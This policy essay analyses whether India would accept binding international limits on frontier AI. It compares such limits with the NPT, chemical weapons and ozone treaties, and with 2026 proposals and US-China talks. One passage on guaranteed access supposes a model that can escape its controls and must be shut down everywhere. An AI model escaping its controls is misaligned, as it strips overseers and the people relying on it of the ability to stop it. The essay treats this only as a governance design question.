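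This explanation can fit almost any delay, because a government that never intends to regulate can also say that the time is not yet right. Vaishnaw's October promise is some evidence that the government was really waiting, but the promised law does not exist yet. Individual members of parliament have introduced their own bills on AI and deepfakes, but these are unlikely to become law, because parliament has not passed a private member's bill since 1970.

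The three explanations lead to different expectations about what Indian negotiators would do with particular proposals.

| Proposal in a negotiation | If India opposes limits | If India lacks capacity | If India wants to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Rejects it in favour of rules on use | Accepts it if other countries help with verification | Accepts it with an expiry date or a right to leave |
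| Licences for frontier models at home | Offers voluntary standards instead | Asks for time, money and shared testing | Wants to design its own system |
| Mandatory reports of serious incidents | Wants reporting to stay voluntary | Accepts, using CERT-In's existing system | Accepts if it can define "serious" itself |

The delayed consultation paper could help distinguish between these explanations. On 8 October Vaishnaw said that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). In Ravindran's guidelines that phrase means building legal requirements into software, for instance by marking AI-generated images automatically. A paper that proposed only such measures and more duties for platforms would continue the present approach and reveal little about India's position on treaties.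 Requiring the most capable models to be tested before release would be a bigger change, because the government would then be regulating the technology itself.

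## Does the nuclear comparison fit AI?

India's domestic rules are a poor guide to how it would treat an AI treaty, so people who expect a refusal usually point to the NPT instead. They seldom spell out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. An international regime is unjust if it gives lasting privileges to the countries that acquired a technology first.
2. Limits on frontier AI would give such privileges to the United States and China.
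3. India should therefore reject limits on frontier AI.

The conclusion also assumes that India should stay out of any unjust regime. Many governments thought the NPT was unfair but joined because they preferred it to no treaty. India could reason the same way about AI if it believed that an AI accident in California or Hangzhou could kill Indians. The argument's earlier claims are also flawed, since the one about justice is too broad and the one about AI is true of only some limits.

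### Being first and staying first

Few people object in principle to patents, which reward an inventor for being first with a monopoly of about twenty years. The NPT is harder to defend because nothing a country has done since 1 January 1967 can move it into the privileged class. The political scientist T. V. Paul made this complaint in 1998, in a passage quoted in *India and China and Nuclear Politics* (2019). He wrote that the treaty "envisions no conditions under which rising powers could acquire nuclear weapons", as if no new great power would ever arise.

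Paul and Trivedi would want different remedies. Trivedi asked for the same restraint from everyone, while an agreement that let rising powers qualify for the privileged group would meet Paul's objection. Indian governments have often been closer to Paul. They have campaigned for decades for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members owe their places to the outcome of the Second World War. They want the Council to add permanent members rather than abolish permanent membership.

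A narrower premise would fit this record better, namely that a privilege is unjust if the excluded countries have no way to earn it.

### Which AI limits would copy the treaty

Some proposals for AI would come close to the nuclear precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips that would build on American export controls. The agreement is meant to keep companies from training frontier systems in countries where the work is more likely to be unsafe or insecure. India would want to know who decides which countries those are. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that a broad AI agreement could still reserve "permanent seats or extra decision-making power" for the countries that lead in AI expertise. If the same countries always held those seats, the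 arrangement would be the nearest thing in AI to the NPT's 1967 cut-off.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz warns that plans built around a club of advanced states risk dividing the world further, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. Under one such plan, "Chips for Peace", members would restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-member countries. But members would also have to regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of AI, so they would accept more restraint than the NPT imposes on the nuclear powers.

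A cap on the largest training runs is a different kind of rule because it need not name any country, and American and Chinese companies would reach it first. The pause that Mithun MK proposed in September would also mainly affect the leading companies. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside frontier companies with access to their training systems, and governments would agree on which capabilities trigger more tests or a temporary halt.

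| Kind of limit | Whom it would restrict now | Resemblance to the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing advanced chips to countries outside a group | Countries that cannot make the chips | Strong, since members keep what they withhold |
| Permanent seats for today's AI leaders | Nobody directly, but other countries have less say | Strong, if the seats never change hands |
| Access to models by nationality | Foreign users | Partial, since a government can change the list overnight |
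| A cap on training runs in every country | American and Chinese companies | Weak, unless the leaders keep an advantage from earlier runs |
| Tests for any model above a set capability | Companies with the strongest models | Weak, if outsiders help to run the tests |

A problem with the cap is that the leading countries would already have trained their best models. If they could keep using those models while nobody else was allowed to train one as large, they would have something that other countries had promised never to make.

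India's nuclear diplomacy contains two conflicting standards for judging the cap, and an Indian diplomat guided by it would have to choose between them. The cap is fair by the standard Trivedi used in 1967, which let the nuclear powers keep the bombs they had, but unfair by the one Ghose used in 1996, which condemned identical rules that preserve one side's lead.

Other countries have made Ghose's objection. In 1946 the United States proposed that every nation, itself included, hand its dangerous nuclear work to an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. They add that the superpowers agreed on the NPT only once each could destroy the other. They doubt that the AI powers will accept limits until those powers share a similar interest in restraint.

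Governments could raise a threshold as safety methods improve, or let it expire, whereas the treaty's date is fixed. This flexibility helps India only if India has a vote, because whoever controls a threshold can also tighten it, as the nuclear suppliers tightened their rules in 2011. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly warns that building verification into AI hardware could leave poorer countries with a system they "can use but cannot govern".

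### Bombs, products and copies

Only governments own nuclear weapons, whereas companies own most frontier AI and sell it to hospitals, banks and armies. According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy often start from this difference and add that AI is digital and hard to detect. She replies that a comparison can be useful because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. AI is closer to semiconductors than to nuclear technology because it has so many uses, according to a commentary carried by LexisNexis.

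AI's wide range of uses makes exclusion from it more harmful than exclusion from nuclear technology. When India was short of uranium, it could burn coal, but a country without good AI might fall behind in dozens of industries at once. The range of uses also makes the NPT's bargain hard to copy. The treaty offers reactors to countries that give up bombs, and inspectors can more or less tell the two apart. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses work by Klein and Patrick, who examined this exchange of access for restraint as a model for AI. Applying the exchange to a model like Mythos would be awkward, because the skill that helps a bank find holes in its software would also help a thief find them.

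Unlike nuclear weapons, most frontier models are available to anyone with a credit card. Kapoor and Zutshi, writing for India's Institute for Competitiveness, describe India as Anthropic's second-largest consumer base, but add that being a customer does not give it control. An Indian bank that relies on Claude is in a position somewhat like Japan's under the American nuclear umbrella, since both depend on a powerful technology that someone else can withdraw. Washington's June 2026 order also covered citizens of its closest allies, though TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* notes that Anthropic's other models kept working.

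Governments can restrict the trade in uranium because it is a physical material that few countries enrich. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck, which is why so many proposals to restrict AI concentrate on them. But a trained model is a file. Unlike with a bomb, competitors can copy some of its abilities by asking it questions, without stealing the file. According to LexisNexis, Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude and training weaker models on its answers.

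Rivals also catch up faster in AI than they did with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, China nineteen years after, and India twenty-nine. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, May 2026) put comparable Chinese AI models seven to eighteen months behind American ones.

A commentary published by IMPRI, an Indian research institute, likens America's position with Mythos to its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, but concedes that a Chinese company might produce an equally powerful model "tomorrow, or the week after". That timing is too optimistic, but a monopoly that might end soon is a strange basis for comparing AI with the NPT.

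A lag of seven to eighteen months may understate the leaders' advantage, because American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The lag also measures China's progress, not India's, and an Indian company that downloads a Chinese model does not learn how to build the next one. The Indian government also cannot use every Chinese model freely. Chaudhuri thinks it would be close to reckless to use closed Chinese models to look for flaws in Indian systems, given the two countries' disputed border. Indian strategists generally distrust open Chinese models too, although he finds that developers care more about what the models can do.

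A short lag could still become a permanent division. Governments wrote the NPT because other countries were catching up. If an AI agreement banned the publication of strong models, Indian developers would lose their best source of such models, and a gap of about a year could last as long as the agreement. India therefore has better grounds to invoke the NPT against a ban on open models than against a cap on training.

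### Do Indian officials mention the treaty?

There is very little sign that Indian officials believe in the nuclear comparison, though such a belief could explain India's conduct even if the comparison is poor. No serving Indian official seems to have publicly cited the NPT in English as a reason to oppose limits on AI, but one may have done so in Hindi or in a closed negotiation.

When Indian leaders compare AI with nuclear technology, they usually focus on the dangers. In 2024 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said AI would be "as dangerous for the world as nuclear bombs once were", NDTV reported. Modi told the Delhi summit in February 2026 that nuclear power was the best example of a technology people had used both to destroy and to build. In the same speech, published by PMIndia as *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said that AI must not be a monopoly and criticised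 countries and companies that want to develop it in secret, but he did not connect his complaint about monopoly to the nuclear comparison.

Modi had another chance to make the nuclear comparison when he addressed the other leaders. According to PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, he said that technology had created divisions in the past and asked them to put the Global South's priorities at the centre of AI governance. But the only threat he illustrated was the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources making paperclips.

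Jaishankar came closer to the old equality argument in September, when he told a meeting of Global South countries that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026). But "divides" is the usual word for unequal access to technology and does not imply an objection to a treaty. India's diplomats also discussed AI this year at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where Ghose had blocked the test ban. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) reports that their statement was about keeping nuclear decisions under human control.

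Commentators compare AI with nuclear history far more freely, but draw incompatible lessons. The Pioneer's *Global AI framework* recommends an agreement like the NPT or a body like the UN's climate panel. Kapoor and Zutshi cite the nuclear programme as proof that India can develop technology in its own way when other countries deny it access. Raja Mohan's *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* (2026) draws on the early years of Indian nuclear diplomacy to recommend that India build more computing capacity, work more closely with the United States, and base its contributions to AI governance on experience rather than rhetoric.

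Chaudhuri's precedent is the 2008 US-India nuclear deal. Because India is not an American treaty ally, it has needed White House backing to get jet engines, drones and nuclear trade. He wants the two governments to agree on a "Trusted AI Corridor", a set of assurances that would let American companies legally share their strongest models with Indian users. If they fail to agree, he expects India to make its market harder to enter. None of this is an argument for refusing limits on AI.

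Officials may have tactical reasons to avoid the subject. India wants to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group and presents itself as a responsible nuclear power, so new complaints about the NPT would be awkward. Old disputes can also influence how diplomats act even if they never mention them. But the American order of June 2026, which sorted people by nationality and took effect at once, gave Indian officials their best opportunity in years to talk about technological apartheid, and they asked for reliable access instead.

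### What India does when it is offered a place

A country left out of something valuable will complain whatever its motives, so India's complaints can't tell us much about why it makes them. Its response to an offer that other countries do not get is better evidence. The four usual explanations predict different things:

- If India acts on principle, it will decline the offer, or accept and press for others to receive the same.
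- If it is bargaining for itself, it will accept and lose interest in the unfairness.
- If development needs come first, it will take chips and models from any supplier and care little about rank.
- If it is aligning with Washington, it will accept American offers and also follow the American line on global rules.

India's conduct in 2026 looks most like bargaining. It joined Pax Silica in February. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it joined nine other countries in another agreement to protect the minerals, chip design and energy networks that AI depends on. *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, by Dhruva Jaishankar and Bean, reports that India was also among the first countries to receive expanded access to Mythos in early June, days before Washington's order.

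After the order, Krishnan of the IT ministry held talks in Washington and said afterwards that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*. In July India was still seeking entry to Anthropic's Glasswing programme as "one of the trusted countries", a phrase quoted in Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026). This language implies that the government did not object to ranking countries by trust.

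At the G7 on 17 June, five days after the order, Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to frontier models for cybersecurity, then said that "democratic nations" should have them to protect their critical infrastructure, according to PMIndia's text. That criterion includes India but excludes China and Vietnam. He may have meant democracies as a minimum, since he did not say that other countries should be denied access. He also praised civil aviation and shipping, which have common rules for all countries, as examples for AI governance. So he wanted universal safety rules and, at least as a start, selective access to the strongest models.

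Development needs explain much of what India asks for, as well as its willingness to host DeepSeek's models. They explain India's approach to Pax Silica less well, because the agreement included no promise of chips, although Indian officials may have expected to get some later.

Alignment with the United States explains India's position on AI supply chains but not on governance. India signed the Paris statement, which the United States did not, and wants AI talks at the UN, while Washington rejects global governance altogether. In September, India hosted the BRICS summit, where Xi proposed cooperation on open-source AI. Jaishankar's speech of 3 December, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026), stressed both national capabilities and trusted partnerships, which sounds more like strategic autonomy than alignment.

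These were fairly easy tests of principle, because nobody has yet offered India a privileged place in a binding AI regime. The 2008 exemption was a harder test, and India accepted it without winning anything for the other countries outside the NPT.

### Joining in order to change the rules

A supporter of India's principles can reply that a country may join an unequal system to change it. India stayed outside the NPT for four decades without changing the treaty, but a member of a consensus-based group can block a bad rule and hold out for a better one. Raja Mohan's advice to anchor global ambitions in national capability belongs to this tradition. On this view, India can accept special access to Mythos without giving up its belief in equal rules, because it needs influence before it can bring them about.

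The reply is a good one, but a government that had joined purely for its own benefit would say the same. India's motives would show in whether it used its influence to help countries still outside. It did so in 2023, when it chaired the G20 and successfully pushed for the African Union to become a full member. India gave up little by doing this, and it was also competing with China for African goodwill, but 55 countries gained a voice in a group that had excluded nearly all of them.

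India's offer to share AI computing infrastructure and models with the Global South does not affect who gets Mythos or who decides where advanced chips may go. The American chip rule of 19 November is a better test of India's motives. The rule, issued within days of the San Francisco Declaration, imposed new licence requirements on exports to Brazil and Indonesia, both large democracies, but not to India. If Indian diplomats objected on behalf of those two countries, that would be good evidence that India was acting on principle, because it would have little to gain.

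## When India might accept binding limits on frontier AI

India has already given up a whole class of weapons by treaty, ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention on 3 September 1996. A week later it voted against the nuclear test ban treaty at the United Nations. Both treaties set the same rules for everyone, so equal rules alone can't explain why India accepted one and refused the other. Its record on chemical weapons, ozone, climate and military AI suggests what else it wants from a treaty.

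### A weapon India could do without

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every party. Each must declare its stocks, destroy them and admit international inspectors, who also visit ordinary chemical plants. India declared 1,044 tonnes of mustard agent in 1997 and finished destroying it in March 2009. Russia and the United States, which had the largest stocks, finished in 2017 and 2023.

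India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention before the United States, Russia, China and Pakistan, all of which ratified it by the end of 1997. India could risk ratifying early because a party may withdraw on 90 days' notice if the treaty endangers its supreme interests.

The convention also suited India. Indian diplomats had helped negotiate the text in Geneva, where any country could block it. Several of Asia's seats on the governing council normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries, including India. Staying out would have hurt Indian exporters, because members restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members. Above all, India could build a nuclear bomb, so it had little use for mustard gas. The precedent therefore shows that India will accept inspections and equal duties when it gives up something it hardly needs.

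India's declaration of its chemical weapons was also somewhat embarrassing, because in August 1992 India and Pakistan had promised each other never to make or acquire them. India acknowledged its stockpile only when the convention required it to. Under an AI treaty, India and the other parties would be equally likely to want to check each other's statements.

### Who pays, and who goes first

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. India still refused to join, arguing that rich countries had done nearly all the damage and that Indian companies would have to buy patented substitutes from them.

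In London in June 1990, governments agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol. They gave it $160 million for three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. India joined in June 1992. Developing countries had been offered extra time to comply since 1987, so India probably joined because of the money, the promise of help with technology, and the protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside it. The fund later agreed to pay India $82 million to close its CFC production, and India did so in 2008, more than a year early.

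India got an even later schedule in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, the climate-warming gases that replaced CFCs. Most developed countries began cutting their use in 2019. China and most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, but India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states have until 2028. India had asked for a 2031 freeze but compromised on the earlier date. It must cut its use by 85% by 2047, eleven years after most developed countries reach that level. India ratified the amendment in 2021, a year before the United States.

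In climate talks India relies on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which holds that all countries share the problem but those that did more to cause it, and can afford more, should do more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets only for developed countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 every country sets its own target, and India's is to reach net zero emissions in 2070, twenty years later than most rich countries. India has stayed in the agreement despite its dissatisfaction with climate finance. In November 2024 an Indian negotiator called a new goal of $300 billion a year an "optical illusion".

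These environmental treaties let poorer countries grow for a while under a common limit, but the same approach would be riskier for AI. A country that uses a small amount of CFCs does a small amount of damage, whereas a single dangerous AI model could do a great deal, wherever someone trains it. A grace period for India would also give American companies a reason to move their largest training runs to Indian data centres. Negotiators could limit the grace period to Indian developers, but investors could get around that by setting up Indian companies.

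### Military AI

India has endorsed the main declarations of the civilian AI summits but has not endorsed similar texts on military AI. It attended meetings on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 but did not endorse the non-binding text from either. At the third meeting, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the text. The United States and China were among those that declined, which makes India's earlier refusals look less unusual.

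India has also resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the UN's expert talks on these weapons in 2017 and 2018. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to ask the secretary-general to collect governments' views on them. India voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Belarus and Mali. It argued that a second process would undermine the expert talks. India abstained on a follow-up resolution a year later.

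The expert talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so India has a veto. Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The delegates agreed only to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

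Security explains India's reluctance to accept a ban on autonomous weapons better than inequality does, because a ban would apply to the leading military powers too. India disputes borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and it expects to need autonomous weapons if those neighbours have them.

India is willing to be almost alone on such matters. On 2 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a text on regional control of conventional arms, moved by Pakistan and Belarus, by 180 votes to 2, with only India and Israel opposed (The New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026). India has long held that arms control is a global issue (Mishra, *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution*, 2026). A regional deal would pair India with Pakistan and probably leave out China. India would object to an AI limit negotiated for South Asia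 on the same grounds.

### Six conditions

India's record suggests six conditions for accepting a binding limit on frontier AI. The Indian government has not published such a list, so this one is an inference. None of the treaties India joined met all six conditions.

The best-supported condition is that the limits leave room for national security. India took part in negotiating the nuclear test ban, which had equal rules and worldwide monitoring, but rejected it, partly because it would have limited India's own defence. India has also stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, even though it makes no exceptions for great powers, because the Indian army uses mines on the borders. But in 1999 India joined a weaker agreement that restricts how countries use mines. This suggests India would accept rules on AI testing or human control more readily than a ban on military models.

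India also wants duties to be either equal for all countries or adjusted for development. It accepted equal duties on chemical weapons and later deadlines for developing countries to phase out ozone-depleting substances, but it rejected the NPT's division of states into nuclear and non-nuclear classes. Indian diplomats have tended to ask for equal duties in treaties on weapons and for adjusted duties, which restrict India less than the United States, in treaties on industry. Frontier AI has both military and commercial uses, so they could argue for either.

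Inspections of the leading countries matter most where cheating would threaten India. Trivedi asked for them in 1967, and the Chemical Weapons Convention provides them. India accepts that the ozone treaty relies mainly on countries' own reports. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier models can be verified and independently audited. India might still worry that Washington would not cooperate, because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds.

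India can evidently accept a treaty written by other countries if it likes the terms, so having a role in drafting matters less than Indian speeches suggest. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, then opened it to all countries. India signed within days. The terms were the same for everyone, India wanted testing to end, and the treaty still allowed underground tests, which India later conducted.

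Guaranteed civilian access has become more important since the American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models. Later that month, New Delhi said that Washington had pledged to maintain AI access (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*). A treaty could make such a pledge binding. India would probably value that more than a general promise of cooperation, because the nuclear suppliers exempted it and then, less than three years later, narrowed what it could buy.

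India accepted limits on ozone-depleting chemicals because it was offered funding, but it joined the chemical weapons ban without such help and paid to destroy its own stockpile. The ozone fund's administrators could calculate what a factory needed to switch to a substitute. Nobody can calculate what India would lose by not training an AI model it has no firm plan to build, so compensation would be hard to negotiate. Funding for Indian inspectors, testing laboratories and public computing would be easier to justify.

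### Where the conditions conflict

If India asks for a military exemption, the United States and China will want one too, and theirs would cover far more powerful systems. Inspectors would then have no right to visit the data centres that worry India most. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this problem by allowing no military exemption, but India had little use for the weapons it gave up. Applying the same tests to military and civilian models, while keeping the details of the military models secret, would partly solve the problem.

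Guaranteed access can also conflict with safety. If a company finds that a model can escape its controls, it should be able to switch the model off everywhere, including in Indian hospitals. A good guarantee would therefore forbid cut-offs based on nationality but allow shutdowns that apply to everyone. The US government would probably resist giving up the power to cut off foreign users during a crisis.

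India's wish to help write the rules conflicts with the need for speed. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the autonomous weapons talks have gone on for about as long without producing rules. AI companies may release several generations of models during a negotiation that long. A small group could move faster, but it would have to include India and other countries that expected the same treatment.

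India's pursuit of its own access to AI could also conflict with its demand for equality among countries. Its quickest way to get chips and models may be a special arrangement with Washington, like the 2008 nuclear deal, but that would leave out most other developing countries.

### The proposals and talks of late 2026

Amodei, of Anthropic, included a three-step plan in his September call for slower AI progress. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Democratic governments and industry would then jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. On 14 September, China's foreign ministry criticized his call to curb its AI development, according to The New Indian Express' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

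On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) explains that government could block a company from training a model as well as releasing it. Amodei now prefers to pace the frontier by stopping models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards, rather than by capping computing power. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day that asked for shared limits on capability but, as Parekh notes, named no role for government.

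Amodei called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026) reported that he would support a complete pause under a verifiable global agreement that included China. He presumably doubts that such an agreement is achievable.

American legislation of this kind would make India somewhat safer by restraining the leading American companies, and it would require nothing of India, though it might delay Indian access to new models. Amodei intends his principles for laws outside the United States too, according to Parekh, so India could put similar tests in the law that Vaishnaw promised in October. But capability thresholds would be harder for India to check than a cap on computing power. Inspectors can count chips without knowing much about AI, while testing whether a model could help make a biological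 weapon requires experts whom India's safety institute is not known to have.

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, he told Trump that the two largest AI powers were responsible for keeping the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

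Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that AI must not launch major military operations without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him defending tight limits on chip sales to China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

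India could probably accept a binding version of the Shenzhen understanding, since its own diplomats argue for human control of nuclear decisions. However, this would limit how armed forces use AI and would not slow the development of frontier models.

### How India has responded

The Indian government's clearest response to the slowdown proposals came on 21 September, when unnamed IT ministry sources told the Press Trust of India that the country was "not at the frontier end of it" and so did not need to halt its own work, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They added that the government was concerned about safety and was already tightening the rules for reporting incidents.

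Those remarks are weaker evidence of India's views on a treaty than they seem. The reporter had asked whether India would slow its own work, and the sources did not object to limits on American and Chinese companies. Their reasoning suggests that a limit high enough to affect only frontier models would not burden India much.

A few days earlier, Vaishnaw had compared AI with nuclear technology to explain why AI was difficult to regulate. He said nuclear technology is "very physical", so people can more easily imagine how to make it safe. An Indian negotiator who accepted this would have doubts about copying nuclear inspections for AI, whether or not they thought the NPT was fair.

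Indian commentators worry more about exclusion. *US-China Thaw* (Singh, 2026), a column on the September summit by the former ambassador K. C. Singh, ran under a headline that called India "frozen out". Singh recalls that Trump had described an earlier meeting with Xi as a "G-2", implying that only two powers mattered. Mithun MK had urged India to start negotiations with Washington, Beijing and the other leading AI powers on a limited slowdown with a fixed review date. He also complained that the Modi government had never publicly argued that some technical progress might need to slow. No minister appears to have responded publicly to Amodei's November essay.

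### Four possible designs

The table applies the six conditions to four kinds of agreement. The judgements about India's response are inferences from its past conduct, and a change of government or a serious AI accident could alter any of them.

| Design | What would suit India | What India would dislike | Likely response (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal threshold for training compute | The same rule for everyone, which American and Chinese companies would reach first | The leaders keep the models they have, and nobody promises access or money | Joins if it has a vote on the threshold and regular reviews |
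| A US-China agreement, opened to others later | The leaders accept limits first, at no cost to India | It has no part in drafting and may not see the inspection results | Welcomes the agreement, then joins late if newcomers get equal terms |
| A licensing club with chip access for members | Reliable chips and models, and recognition as a trusted partner | Washington could change the terms, and China would probably be outside | Joins if invited early, and calls the club discriminatory if left out |
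| An agency like the IAEA | A seat on the board, technical help and a link to the United Nations | Inspectors might visit the leading countries only by invitation | Supports creating it, then bargains hard over inspections |

The universal threshold is closest to what Trivedi wanted, but it offers India nothing in return. India would be more likely to accept it with guaranteed access and help with testing. The threshold would also need to allow for the computing power India expects to have some years from now, or take effect later for countries that are behind.

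The 1963 treaty shows that India might accept a US-China agreement despite its resentment of a "G-2". Much would depend on the terms on which other countries could join. India might well join if it could sign the same text with the same rights as the two founders. If the founders kept permanent control over the threshold, though, India would have good grounds for comparing the agreement with the NPT.

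India would probably find the licensing club the easiest design to join, because it has accepted similar offers before, from the nuclear exception to Pax Silica. But this design would also do the least to reduce catastrophic risk if China stayed out and kept training. India would get chips but remain exposed to an accident in a Chinese laboratory. Joining would also make it awkward for India to keep speaking for countries that the club refused.

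An international AI agency would fit India's diplomacy best. India helped to found the IAEA in 1957 and has sat on its board ever since, because the agency reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including the leader in each region. A similar rule for AI would favour India without naming it, and other countries could qualify later as they advanced. But India could not accept an agency that inspected some countries more lightly than others, as the IAEA does with the five nuclear-weapon states.

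The agency would also have the most trouble winning over Washington. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union both objected. Governments that disagree this much about where to discuss AI are a long way from agreeing to create inspectors.

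### Would India wait until it had a frontier model?

A more pessimistic view is that India would refuse binding limits of any design until it had a frontier model of its own. Its nuclear history gives this view some support. India rejected the test ban in 1996, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and only then offered to make its moratorium formal. It also missed the NPT's cut-off for recognised nuclear-weapon states by seven years, and a strategist could conclude that a country should reach the frontier before anyone writes the next treaty. On this view, opening negotiations might even make India speed up its AI development.

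Some official remarks also suggest that India would be reluctant to accept limits. In June, Krishnan, of the IT ministry, said India "won't be second to anybody" in developing models (The Pioneer, *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models*, 2026). But he was launching a video model with 14 billion parameters, which is far from the frontier. Slowing down could also delay capabilities India is only beginning to build, according to Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026).

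The government, however, does not seem to be racing to build a frontier model. The ministry's sources said that India had never necessarily intended to build one. In November Vaishnaw repeated that the aim was to become the world's capital of AI applications, according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026). The spending fits these statements. By July the IndiaAI Mission had allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time among 237 projects, Business Standard reports. If every chip were an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, that would amount to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the lower threshold that the Strategic Foresight Group proposed. The 9.3 million figure is probably incomplete, because Sarvam's grant alone should come to about 18 million hours, but even the two combined would fall well short of the threshold.

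India also accepted limits on CFCs when its people used very little of them, in return for money, technology and extra time to comply. Building a frontier model would not give India the lasting status that testing a bomb before 1967 would have given it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a frontier model becomes ordinary within a year or two. India would have to keep spending to stay at the frontier, while a right to vote on the threshold would last as long as the treaty.

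India may still reject a limit that it thinks would weaken its defences. Indian officials sought access to Mythos to protect power grids and payment systems. If they come to see frontier models as weapons that China has and India lacks, India is more likely to refuse a limit, as it did with the nuclear test ban, than to accept one, as it did with the ozone treaty. A limit would also restrict India more as Indian companies install more chips. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have little effect on India in 2027, but if Reliance fills its planned data centre at Jamnagar, the same threshold would block a training run that an Indian company could otherwise finish in weeks.
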